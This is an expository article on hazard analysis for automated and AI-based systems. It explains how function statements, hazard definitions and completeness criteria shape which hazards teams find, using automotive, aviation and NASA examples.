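# How the wording of an AI system's function affects which hazards are found

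## Hazards, functions and levels of description

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm before it does. A team lists dangerous conditions, judges how serious each one is, and sets requirements to prevent or contain them. Builders of nuclear power plants and passenger aircraft have long relied on it. According to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), AI developers have been slow to adopt it.

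Many hazard lists start from the system's functions. In functional hazard analysis (FHA), assessors take each function, ask how it could go wrong and trace the effects. They can only ask about functions that somebody has written down, and they work from the written wording. A team that reads "slow the car when the driver presses the pedal" will ask what happens if the driver presses the pedal and the car does not slow. It is less likely to ask what happens if the car fails to brake when it should and nobody is pressing the pedal. The team would easily notice that failure if the function were written as "keep the car from hitting things".

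### The basic terms

*Harm* is injury to people or damage to something else they value, such as a cyclist's broken leg. A *hazard* is a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, such as a car following a cyclist too closely. It is a hazard even if the car never hits the cyclist. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so following too closely is a greater risk at high speed than at walking pace.

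A *function* is something that designers want a system or component to do, stated without saying how, such as "slow the car on demand". A *function statement* is the wording of the function given to assessors. A *specification* defines what counts as performing the function properly, such as stopping from 100 km/h within 40 metres on dry asphalt. A *failure* occurs when a part can no longer do its job, or do it within the specified limits, as when a brake hose bursts. A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules, such as a neural network trained on labelled pictures to find pedestrians in camera images.

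Failures and hazards often occur separately. A reading lamp that stops working has failed but endangers no one. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the opposite case, in which the Mars Polar Lander was lost although no component had broken. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software requirements did not include them, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

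### Competing definitions of a hazard

Safety engineers define "hazard" in different ways, and the definition they choose determines which dangers they can list. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some context. Its handbook, by Leveson and Thomas, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, which can include a death, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information.

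At a nuclear plant, for example, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers control neither, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. The definition does not include what caused the dangerous state, so "brake failure" does not qualify, because it names a cause inside one component. "Aircraft in flight" does not qualify either, because although it could precede a crash, it is not a state that engineers are trying to prevent.

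ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, includes the cause in its definition of a hazard. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains, the standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the "item", meaning the system under analysis. Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or unintended behaviour, with respect to the item's design intent. Harm means physical injury or damage to people, so damage to an empty car does not count. Under these definitions, a car that does exactly what its designers specified cannot present a hazard. Koopman and Widen call this an implicit assumption that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) says more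 directly that functional safety, as the standard defines it, is not concerned with the safety of intended behaviour.

An American recall shows how an analysis that looks only for malfunctions can miss a hazard. Koopman and Widen describe a driving automation system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph because its developers had programmed it to do so. This was a *deviation*, a departure from the desired behaviour whatever its cause, but not a *malfunction*, a failure inside the system to perform a function as specified. It was clearly a hazard on the STPA definition, since an unseen pedestrian is enough for a car entering a junction without stopping to cause a loss.

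*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) concludes that the ISO definition of malfunctioning behaviour is wide enough to apply to automated driving, because it includes unintended behaviour as well as failures. The definition covers a car that brakes hard for a shadow, since no designer intended that. Whether it covers the rolling stop depends on how the intended function is worded. Rolling through is a malfunction if the function is "obey traffic law", but correct operation if the function is "cross at up to 5.6 mph when the junction is clear". Under ISO 26262, the function statement therefore prompts the assessors' questions and also determines which of their answers count as hazards.

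*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) borrows the safety writer Ericson's idea of a hazard as a "before" state, which turns into an accident when a hazardous element, an initiating mechanism and a target come together. The initiating mechanism can be a malfunction, but it can also be driving in weather or surroundings beyond the vehicle's limits.

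The car industry's own answer to the gap is a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from incomplete specifications and from technical limits, such as a radar pulse that never returns an echo. It goes a good way towards closing the gap, though Koopman and Widen observe that it still assumes losses will come mainly from crashes. They contrast this with San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. A robotaxi that stops dead because it cannot handle a situation may avoid a collision and still block a fire engine. (None of the incidents definitively led to injury, but delay to a fire crew is a danger in itself.)

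*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes a further restriction in ISO 26262. Assessors must state hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, but while examining one item they assume that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly. Both standards are due to change. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation from an automotive engineering firm, gives late 2027 as the likely date for the next edition of ISO 26262. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body, lists October 2025 as the start of work on a new ISO 21448.

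The same dispute has arisen over AI more generally. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers too often treat a system as safe when it meets its intent, whereas safety engineers ask what harm the intent itself might cause. One of her examples is a requirement that an automated car get into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. A car could meet this requirement by cutting across traffic. The matching safety requirement therefore forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would force a road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

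The broad definition of a hazard, as a condition that can lead to harm whatever its cause, is better for comparing wordings. It includes the hazards of ISO 26262 and also those that arise when everything works as specified.

### One car, four function statements

Engineers could describe the function of an automated car in at least four ways.

| Kind of statement | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
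| Purpose | Carry people from A to B without harming anyone | The car, its passengers and everyone it meets |
| Task | Keep to the lane and keep a safe distance | The car's movement in traffic |
| Component | Detect pedestrians and report their positions | The perception software |
| Score | Label image regions with an error rate below a threshold on test data | A trained network and a fixed set of images |

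None of these functions is the only correct one. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airport, which is a means of travel for passengers, a source of revenue for the local government and a source of customers for the shops inside. The purpose determines which parts of the airport belong to the system, such as check-in counters and taxiways for the airline's purpose, or shops and shoppers for the commercial one. They conclude that people analysing a system have to state its purpose and agree on it.

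Engineers already have an agreed way to divide up the work of driving a car. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the ISO counterpart of the widely used American document SAE J3016, separates strategic functions (whether, when and where to travel) from tactical ones such as planning a manoeuvre and operational ones such as steering and braking. The purpose statement spans all of them. The task statement is much narrower than it sounds, because it leaves out the choice of destination as well as signalling and sounding the horn, which the taxonomy lists as a separate driving subtask. Detecting pedestrians belongs to yet another subtask, monitoring the driving environment.

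All four statements also depend on where and when the car drives. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the conditions its designers built it for. These can include limits on geography, time of day and type of road (BSI, *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). According to guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the car drives safely inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

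### Abstraction is not scope

The function statements lower in the table are more detailed and cover less of the car. These are two separate changes, though they are easy to confuse. The *level of abstraction* is how much detail a statement includes, with more abstract statements including less. *Scope* is how much of the system and the world around it the statement covers.

Engineering practice encourages the mix-up. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022), a review of methods that analyse safety from models of a design, treats abstraction as a matter of detail and distinguishes three levels: function, architecture and component. Analysts use the function level early in a project and the component level during detailed design, so they are usually looking at small parts when they get to the details.

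How much of a system a description covers can vary separately from how detailed it is. "Warn of people in the way" covers only the perception software and has hardly any detail, while a shuttle's complete driving plan, with a speed and a stopping distance for every stretch of road, covers the whole vehicle in great detail.

Moving from an end to a means also differs logically from dividing a whole into parts. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a paper on how software engineers misunderstand requirements, discusses i\*, a notation for modelling goals. In i\*, the step from a goal to a task is a step from an end to a means, and the means are alternatives joined by "or". The parts of a whole are joined by "and". A car can keep a safe distance by braking or by changing lanes, so adding "by braking" to the function statement rules out changing lanes. The car also needs all of its brakes, steering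 and perception software, and narrowing the scope to one of them removes the others from view.

An assessor can use the distinction between scope and detail to decide how to repair a hazard list. If the list for the pedestrian detector has no entry for blocking a fire engine, the assessor has to widen the scope to include the car and the street. A vaguer description of the detector will not add the hazard, because fire engines and traffic lanes are outside the detector's scope. If the list for the whole car reads only "car harms someone", the scope is already wide enough, but the list lacks detail.

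HORIBA MIRA recalls that the term "item" in ISO 26262 was written with separate systems in mind, such as braking or steering. Manufacturers now concentrate many functions in a few central computers, so it is less obvious where one item ends. Omissions also carry over from one level of design to the next. *A Never-Ending Story* notes that the design of a braking system becomes the definition from which others build its software, so anything the first team leaves out is missing from that definition too.

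### Why wording matters more for a learned component

A programmer who writes braking software decides what it will do with each kind of input, and a reviewer can compare those decisions with the specification. The developers of a learned component decide how it will learn. They choose the type of model, the training examples and an objective, a number that training pushes down. In a common form the objective is the average error over the examples:

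(1/n) × Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the component, each xᵢ is one of n training images, and yᵢ is its correct label. The sum covers only the collected images, so performance on data unlike the training data is, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) puts it, underspecified by definition. The data and the objective stand in for part of the specification, but they don't specify what the component should do outside the data.

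A good test score does not fill the gap. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. In each area, the same training procedure could produce many models that scored equally well on examples held out from training but behaved very differently in use. A stated score therefore fits many different components, some of which may be dangerous on the road.

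The natural remedy is to write the missing specification, but this is hard for perception. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of "pedestrian", which Merriam-Webster defines as a person going on foot, a definition that excludes wheelchair users. Engineers can write "person" instead, which is closer to what they meant, but they still have to connect the word to patterns of pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) shows that formally defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head does not solve this, because it replaces one unspecifiable concept with four more.

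*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that learned components break one of the standard's assumptions, which is that engineers specify a component's behaviour fully and can check each refinement against that specification. The paper suggests that some perception tasks may be "inherently unspecifiable", and recommends partial specifications where engineers can write them. The white paper goes further and allows that data may sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function. It also concedes that the difficulty of specifying "pedestrian" is not unique to machine learning, since the Mars lander ran conventional software and its requirements were also incomplete. The difference is one of degree, because the lander's missing requirement could have been written in a sentence.

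Koopman and Widen give the example of a network trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing, which may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The phrase "detect pedestrians" still includes that worker, so an assessor who starts from it can ask what happens if the detector misses them. An assessor who starts from the error rate would first have to find out whether the test images show anyone in yellow.

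## Functional hazard analysis step by step

Functional hazard analysis (FHA) comes from military and aircraft engineering, where it is often called functional hazard assessment. *Defining a Modelling Language to Support Functional Hazard Assessment* (Hulse, Mbaye and Irshad, 2024) traces its history. From the earliest days of safety engineering, engineers examined failures function by function as part of a US military procedure called MIL-P-1629. FHA became a separate step in 1996, in a civil aviation guide called ARP4761, and entered the US military standard MIL-STD-882E in 2012.

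An FHA needs only a list of what the system has to do, so a team can start before a design exists. For example, they can ask what happens if an aircraft fails to slow down on the runway before anyone has decided how it will brake. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, a guidance page for defence projects, lists this as an advantage because the answers can still influence big decisions, such as whether to rely on software for a function and where to add a backup. But FHA is poor at finding hazards that come from particular components or from where they sit, such as a hot pipe next to a fuel line, so the Ministry tells engineers to combine it with other techniques.

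### What the standards require

Civil aircraft engineers now use ARP4761A, a revised edition of the aviation guide. They carry out the analysis first for the whole aircraft and then for each of its systems, as Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues explain in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*. They record functions, phases of operation, failure conditions, effects and mitigations in a table. The guide specifies the table's columns and gives examples, but has very little on how to identify the functions. Hulse and colleagues also criticize FHA standards in general for describing the format of the output more than the analysis that produces it.

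Functional hazard analysis is Task 208 in MIL-STD-882E. *Functional Hazard Analysis*, by the safety engineering trainer Simon (2025), explains that engineers use it to mark functions that could lead to a hazard for further study. The task is optional unless a contract asks for it. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a contract that cites the standard without naming a task makes only two of the standard's sections mandatory. The current version dates from September 2023, but a 2024 presentation by the US Joint System Safety Standards Working Group listed revising, replacing and cancelling the standard as options.

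The British guidance is more specific about which functions to list and which questions to ask of them.

### From a list of functions to requirements

The first step is to list the functions. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the list to include obvious functions, such as controlling an aircraft's thrust, as well as "non-obvious" ones, warnings, functions that protect against hazards, and functions that people perform. It wants the list to extend down to the lowest-level functions in the design.

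The assessors then ask how each function could go wrong. It might be absent or only partly available, as when a ship can turn to port but not to starboard. It might operate when nobody wants it to, as when a broken interlock lets a radar transmit. It might come too early or too late, or a person might do the right things in the wrong order. The Ministry also asks what hazards arise when the function works normally. A team that asks this would list the rolling stop as a hazard regardless of how the developers had worded the function.

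Many teams use guidewords for this step, borrowing them from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). HAZOP began in chemical plants, where teams applied the words to flows of material (Hawkins, *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*). For example, "more" applied to the flow in a pipe suggests a pipe with too much in it. Car engineers usually apply the words to functions and can adapt them. For perception software, "non-existent" suggests a detector that reports an object where there is none. For planning software, "physically not possible" suggests a route that the car cannot follow. Hawkins says that a HAZOP's success depends on how the team interprets its guidewords, and that there is little guidance on doing this for automated driving.

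Next, the team places each failure in a phase of operation and traces its effects. In an example the Ministry adapts from the aviation guide, an aircraft loses the ability to slow down on the ground. If the crew has no warning, the aircraft runs off the runway at high speed on landing, which is "catastrophic", or bumps into a terminal or a vehicle during taxiing, which is "major". The table labels all four cases as unannounced, but in the other two the crew evidently knows about the loss. On landing, that crew can choose a more suitable airport and prepare the passengers, which reduces the severity to "hazardous". During taxiing, it can steer clear of obstacles, and there is no safety effect. A warning can therefore reduce the severity of a failure without preventing it, which is a good reason to include warnings in the list of functions.

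A failure can also affect other functions. Losing an oil cooler endangers whatever the oil was cooling, and a failed component may give off electromagnetic interference that disturbs equipment it isn't connected to.

The severity of the effects determines how strict the requirements are. In the aircraft example, the unannounced loss of braking during taxiing has a target probability of at most 1 in 100,000. Mbaye and colleagues add that the severity ratings determine how rigorously engineers must check each function later. An aircraft developed from a poor FHA can therefore pass thorough tests against the wrong requirements.

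Carmakers that follow ISO 26262 rate each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how easily the driver can prevent the harm). Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Carmakers then set a *safety goal*, a top-level safety requirement, for each hazard.

### One function of a car

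Suppose engineers give the assessors the function "slow the car when the driving software requests it". Part of the resulting table might look like this, with rough severity ratings for illustration.

| Failure condition | Situation | Effect | Severity | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking | Approaching a red light | Car enters crossing traffic | Fatal | No single fault may remove all braking |
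| No braking | Crawling round a car park | Car bumps a wall | Minor | Covered by the row above |
| Too little braking | Queue ahead on a motorway | Car hits the last vehicle | Fatal | Detect weak brakes and reduce speed |
| Braking without a request | Motorway, lorry close behind | Lorry hits the car | Fatal | Limit how hard and how long the car brakes without a request |
| Braking too late | Approaching a pedestrian crossing | Car stops on the crossing | Serious | Start braking within a set time of the request |
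| Brakes stay on | Crossing a railway line | Car is stuck on the track | Fatal | Provide another way to release the brakes |

How severe a failure is depends on the situation. Brakes that stay on are a nuisance when a car is in a driveway but deadly when it is on a railway line. An assessor who considers only driveways might rate the failure as harmless.

The table has no row for a cyclist whom the car's detector misses, because the software then never requests braking.

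### The grid of questions

Because assessors apply the same guidewords to every function in every phase, the whole analysis fits in a grid:

number of questions = functions × guidewords × phases

Ten functions, seven guidewords and five phases give 350 questions. A team can work through all of them, and a reviewer can check that every question has an answer. This is an advantage over brainstorming, where nobody can tell how many ideas remain. However, a team can easily mistake a complete grid for a complete list of hazards.

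Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) worked through a grid of functions and guidewords in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. A lane-centring system uses cameras or other sensors to find the edges of the lane, calculates how far the car is from its intended path, and corrects the error with the steering or sometimes the brakes.

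The analysts listed 24 functions, including "detect left lane/roadway markings" and "store relevant data". They applied seven guidewords to each: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested and locked function. For the function that calculates the steering correction, "incorrect direction" meant a correction towards the wrong side, "not requested" meant a correction when the car was already on its path, and "locked function" meant the same correction wherever the car was. All seven guidewords led the analysts to a way the car could leave its lane.

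Applying seven guidewords to each of 24 functions gives 168 prompts. Some prompts produced no malfunction and others could produce more than one, so the number of malfunctions per function ranged from four, for switching the system on, to ten, for detecting the road environment. Of the 153 malfunctions, 113 could lead to a hazard for the whole vehicle, but none of these were among the six for storing data.

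The 113 malfunctions led to only five vehicle-level hazards:

- too little steering, so that the car leaves its lane;
- too much steering, with the same result;
- unexpected loss of lane centring;
- a badly coordinated handover between driver and system;
- interference with other vehicle systems.

Hawkins describes this HAZOP as very detailed about components but less focused on the vehicle's behaviour. The results support this, since most of the 113 malfunctions lead to the same few dangerous conditions. The analysts also applied STPA to the system and found a further hazard, in which neither the driver nor the car is steering, but they counted it as part of the handover problem.

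The team left driving situations until the risk assessment, where the ratings depended on what the driver was doing. The five hazards ranged from level B to level D for systems that keep the driver engaged, but the team rated every hazard D for systems that let the driver's attention drift and for all higher levels of automation.

Analysts still have to judge whether the malfunction a prompt suggests is hazardous. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) contains the full tables of these judgements, and some are hard to reconcile. For the function of switching off when the driver asks, the analysts rated "does not deactivate" as hazardous, because it upsets the handover to the driver, but rated "stuck in activated mode" as not hazardous. A driver pressing the off switch would struggle to tell the two apart. For the function of switching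 on, they rated "does not activate" as harmless but thought that "stuck in deactivated mode" could let the car leave its lane. The analysts may have pictured different situations for the two malfunctions in each pair, but the tables do not record any.

Becker and colleagues note that their list depends on how they defined the system, how they interpreted the guidewords and what they judged to be a malfunction, and they do not present it as exhaustive.

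### Functions that nobody listed

If a team forgets a function, the grid has no row for it, so the team can fill every cell without noticing the gap. With seven guidewords and five phases, each forgotten function leaves 35 questions unasked. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that the hazard list may be incomplete if the system description leaves out subsidiary or non-obvious functions.

Braking has a function of this kind. When a car slows down, its brake lamps warn the driver behind. A team that lists "slow the car" but not "show that the car is slowing" can study the brakes thoroughly and still miss the hazard of a failed brake lamp.

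Some omissions are deliberate. Becker and colleagues assumed that their system only keeps the car in its lane and does not steer round obstacles. Their five hazards therefore leave out a car that stays in its lane and hits a stopped lorry, unless the system was interfering with another one that was trying to avoid the lorry. They also counted only faults in the electronics as causes, so their table has rows for failing to detect a lane marking, but the study does not cover failures caused by poor light. These limits are reasonable for a study that follows ISO 26262, and the analysts say that other dangers need further analysis. However, the finished grid does not show what they excluded.

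Automation makes omissions more likely, because people perform many functions that nobody has had to write down. Mbaye and colleagues give the example of bad weather. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot is expected to notice and deal with it, and failing to do so counts as human error. On an aircraft that flies itself, this may be the system's job, so somebody has to add it to the function list. The functions also change with the mission, since a drone that watches wildfires does different work from one that delivers supplies. The researchers report that function lists often vary with the expert who writes them.

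The lane-centring grid also leaves out combinations of failures, because it covers one function at a time. Its 24 functions form 276 pairs, and applying seven guidewords to both members of each pair would give 13,524 combinations, too many for a team to discuss one by one. Many would be uninteresting, but the grid provides no way to identify the ones that matter.

### NASA's modelling language

Experts also disagree about what a function is. Hulse and colleagues find that engineers confuse functions with tasks and with components. An aircraft's ability to fly is a function and has to last for the whole journey. A left turn is a task, which the aircraft either completes or doesn't. An aileron is a component. The distinction affects the analysis because some failures, such as happening too late, can apply to a turn but not to an aileron. Components also rarely match functions one to one. A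 car's wheels support its frame, move it forward and control its path, so an assessor who writes only "wheel fails" may consider the loss of one of these functions and miss the others.

The diagrams that assessors use can mislead them further. NASA's *FRDL*, the specification of a new modelling language, criticises the plain hierarchy, in which each function divides into smaller ones. Guidance on FHA in ARP4761A refers to such diagrams. Taken literally, a hierarchy implies that a function fails whenever one of its parts does, which overlooks backups. It also doesn't show how the parts affect one another. Another common diagram links functions with arrows in the order they happen, which suggests that trouble only moves forward. But a blocked outlet pipe can make water back up, overfill the tank before it and burst the pipes.

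The Functional Reasoning Design Language (FRDL) is NASA's attempt to improve on this. An FRDL diagram has boxes for functions and separate shapes for whatever the functions share, such as electricity, a position or a radio channel. Arrows between them show the conditions under which a change in one affects another, and effects can travel in both directions. To trace a hazard, the analyst assumes a fault in one function, works out how it affects everything that function shares, then checks each function connected to those things. The analyst repeats this until no new effects appear, and can also follow the arrows backwards to look for causes.

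Hulse and colleagues demonstrated FRDL on a drone that flies itself to a wildfire, maps the area and drops fire retardant. In an ordinary block diagram, a motor failure belongs to the function "acquire thrust", and an analyst can easily see only that the drone will not reach the fire or drop its retardant. In the FRDL diagram, the failure belongs to "Aviate", which shares an electricity supply with other functions. The analyst can therefore also see that the failed motor might draw power abnormally and affect the rest of the drone.

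This is one fault in a small demonstration, and the researchers did not include a full hazard assessment. They acknowledge that FRDL takes more effort to set up, and they call for experiments on whether designers who use it identify more hazards. Hulse, Mbaye and Irshad later applied FRDL to a self-driving rover in *The Functional Reasoning Design Language (FRDL)* (2025) and found that it helped them identify causes and effects better than a traditional failure analysis did. Because they had designed the language themselves, the comparison is weak evidence of how much it would help anyone else.

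According to NASA's *Intro to Hazard Analysis with the Functional Reasoning Design Language (FRDL)*, analysts using FRDL must also judge how to represent the system, what to assume as they trace effects and when to stop. Sometimes the diagram lacks a connection they need, and they have to add it. Tracing effects can reveal a missing function in the same way, but only if some fault leads the analyst towards it.

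Mbaye and colleagues propose using software to search accident and incident reports for failures that the analysts have not considered, and simulations to test many situations, including several faults at once. Reports from piloted aircraft could reveal jobs that an automated aircraft will have to take over from pilots. The proposal is still a concept, and they accept that there may be few relevant reports for the newest kinds of aircraft.

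## What it means for a hazard list to be complete

A team can fill in every cell of an FHA grid and still miss a hazard. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Squair (2016) asked a mailing list of safety specialists whether FHA finds all the hazards it should. His project was about to start a large round of FHA, and the standards seemed to him to deal with one failure at a time. The specialists who replied disagreed about whether anyone can know that a hazard list is complete.

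"Complete" can mean at least four things here:

- The specification says what to do for every input.
- The function list covers everything the system does.
- The hazard list covers every way the system could cause harm.
- The safety goals are sufficient, so a system that meets all of them is safe.

### How the four claims come apart

For six years, scientists missed a hole in the ozone layer over the South Pole because a computer program suppressed the readings that showed it. Its programmers had assumed that such extreme values must be errors. Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, use the case to argue that software should at least log such readings. The program covered extreme values, but its rule for them was wrong, and evidently nobody had listed the failure to report real depletion as a hazard.

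Jaffe and Leveson also describe a chemical reactor whose computer counted the turns of a metering pump. After engineers took the computer off-line to change its software, it resumed from the old count, and the reactor received too much material. A function list that included "count the pump's turns" would have covered what the computer was doing, but the danger came from turns it had not counted. Spriggs (2016), replying to Squair, recommends starting instead with "What do we not want to happen?" and then asking whether the system, including its people and procedures, could bring it about. A team that did this for the reactor would probably have listed "too much material" before considering how the computer counted turns.

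A good hazard list can still lead to inadequate safety goals. Suppose engineers list "doors open while the train is moving" and require the software to keep the doors shut whenever the measured speed is above zero. If the wheels lock and slide on icy rails, a sensor that counts their turns will read zero. The software can then open the doors of a moving train without breaking its safety goal.

A safety goal can also protect against hazards missing from the list it was based on. A team might limit a delivery robot to a slow walking pace because it is worried about children, and so protect people from collisions it never considered.

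### A response for every input

Engineers can define the claim about inputs exactly. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) sets out criteria for finding errors in software requirements. It treats the software as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them when something happens. The researchers later extended the original 26 criteria to nearly 60, according to Leveson (2000) in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*.

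Some of the criteria concern what Leveson calls robustness. Every state must have a rule for every possible input, and also a rule for what to do if no input arrives within a given time. In logical terms, if C₁ to Cₙ are the conditions on the rules for leaving a state, then

C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ

must always be true. A specification with a rule for readings above 5 therefore also needs one for readings of 5 or below, and another for no reading at all.

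Other criteria cover things that authors of specifications often forget. Jaffe and Leveson's 1989 report gives examples of what can go wrong.

| Subject | What the specification should include | Example of an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | How the software finds out what happened while it was off | The overfilled reactor |
| Heavy load | What to do when inputs arrive too fast | An Australian bank's cash machines paid out money that customers did not have |
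| Reversal | An output that cancels or updates an earlier one | A controller learns that an aircraft is too low, but not that it has climbed back to a safe height |

Engineers turned the criteria into checklists for radar systems and for the Japanese module of the space station, among other projects. They told the researchers that the criteria were very useful for finding flaws but hard to apply as a checklist. Leveson therefore built many of them into a specification language. Its forms have a space for each item, which authors must fill in or mark as not applicable. When she specified a simple switch that turns on a device as an aircraft descends, the criteria exposed a flaw in her first version.

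The rule about conditions is easy to satisfy with a vague specification. "If a pedestrian is ahead, brake; otherwise, drive on" covers every case in two requirements. If the condition is instead "if the detector reports a pedestrian within 50 metres, in a reading less than a tenth of a second old", the rule also requires a response to more distant pedestrians and another to older readings. As Jaffe and Leveson explain, the more assumptions authors write into the conditions, the more unexpected events the rule requires them to handle. The wording of a specification therefore affects how many gaps this check can find, much as the wording of a function affects which hazards an FHA identifies.

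No check of a specification can determine which functions the system ought to have. An autopilot may or may not control the throttle, and nobody can tell from the rest of its specification whether it should. Jaffe and Leveson call this a question of *external completeness*, which systems engineers have to settle by studying the application. Their own criteria test *internal completeness*, meaning whether the specification includes everything that its existing contents make necessary. An internally complete specification can become incomplete during a project. For example, if engineers choose a processor that gives 30 milliseconds' warning of a power loss, the specification then needs a response to that warning.

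Leveson asks whether a specification is sufficient to separate acceptable designs from unacceptable ones. She does not aim for absolute completeness, since the only complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. For a dangerous system, she suggests basing the test partly on safety constraints, which may come from a hazard analysis. If that analysis missed a danger, a specification can pass the test and still allow a dangerous design.

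### Assumptions about the world

The train doors opened because of a false assumption about the sensor. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the general point in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave summarises it by saying that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". People want something to be true of trains and passengers, and they use software to make it true.

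The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, gives the paper's definitions. A *requirement* describes the world as the customer would like it to be. *Domain knowledge* describes the world as it is with or without the machine. A *specification* describes something engineers can build directly that helps to satisfy the requirement. Van Lamsweerde (2003), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, writes the relationship between them as

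{specification, domain knowledge} ⊨ requirement

where ⊨ means that whatever is on the right must be true if everything on the left is. One of his examples of domain knowledge is that a train is moving exactly when its measured speed is not zero. Combined with "keep the doors shut whenever the measured speed is not zero", and working doors, this gives "the doors are shut whenever the train is moving". On icy rails, the reasoning is still valid and the software still meets its specification, but the domain knowledge is false and so the requirement can fail.

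Moving a system to a new place can have the same effect. Jaffe and Leveson describe American air traffic control software that British controllers adopted. Its designers had not allowed for zero longitude, which does not cross the United States, so the computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian.

Safety goals make a system safe only if certain assumptions about roads, weather, sensors and people hold. Leveson warns that a specification can have a rule for every input in every state and still leave some of its assumptions about the environment unstated. An assessor who wants to show that the safety goals are sufficient therefore also needs a complete list of assumptions.

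### The argument that completeness is impossible

It is hard to see how anyone could finish such a list. According to *What is System Safety?*, an undated chapter from the research group of the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, hazard analysts widely believe that there is no way to tell whether they have found every hazard. The argument for this view can be set out in steps:

1. Whether a state of a system can lead to harm depends on the world around it.
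2. No list of what exists or could happen in the world is ever finished.
3. A hazard list can be complete only if it rests on a finished list of the things its hazards depend on.
4. Therefore no hazard list is complete.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A robotaxi endangers nobody by stopping in an empty street, but it might if it stops in front of a fire engine.

The second premise treats the world as open. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of how databases of facts deal with missing entries, explains the term. Under a *closed-world assumption*, any statement missing from the database is false, while under an *open-world assumption*, it might be true or false. A railway timetable is close to a closed world because an unlisted train does not normally run, but a street is open because something no engineer has listed can still appear there.

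The third premise is the weakest. A hazard list can cover things its writers never thought of if its wording is general enough. "The car is heading for a solid object" covers a wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry, even if nobody on the team imagined one. *What is System Safety?* makes the task more manageable in a similar way, by asking analysts to find at least one dangerous condition that comes before each possible accident instead of describing every accident separately. But wording can be so general that it doesn't help a designer, as with "the car harms someone", which covers every injury.

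Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because a team could list every hazard by luck. The argument supports the weaker conclusion that the team could not know its list was complete, which is still a serious problem for an assessor who has to sign it off.

### Ladkin's completeness question

In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) poses the *completeness question* about a hazard list, "Have you thought of everything?", and then asks for the evidence, "If yes, how do you know?"

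He says that neither HAZOP nor failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can answer this question. A HAZOP team chooses a representation of the system, such as a diagram, and lists the objects in it and their properties. It then asks what would happen if each property went beyond its intended range. The team can show that it has considered every property on its list, but it cannot use the method to show that the diagram included everything that matters. Choosing the diagram takes skill and experience. An FMEA lists the ways that equipment could fail and traces the effects, so it depends in the same way on its list of equipment, and it covers only failures. As *What is System Safety?* points out, a car can be going too fast for the conditions without anything having failed.

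Ladkin nevertheless rejects the view that completeness is impossible. In his reply to Squair, he recommends that a team state an objective criterion and show that its list contains every hazard that meets the criterion (Ladkin, 2016). A list that passes this test has *relative completeness*. The team should then try to describe what the criterion leaves out. The criterion can be a vocabulary of the system's objects, their properties and the relations between them. The list must then contain every hazard that the vocabulary can express. Ladkin's group has developed this into a procedure called Ontological Hazard Analysis.

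A vocabulary might describe only one car, which is either moving or stopped, and one person, who is either in its path or not. It can express four situations, and only a moving car with a person in its path is a hazard. A list with that single entry is complete relative to the vocabulary. The list omits a stopped car that blocks a fire engine, because the vocabulary has no term for a fire engine.

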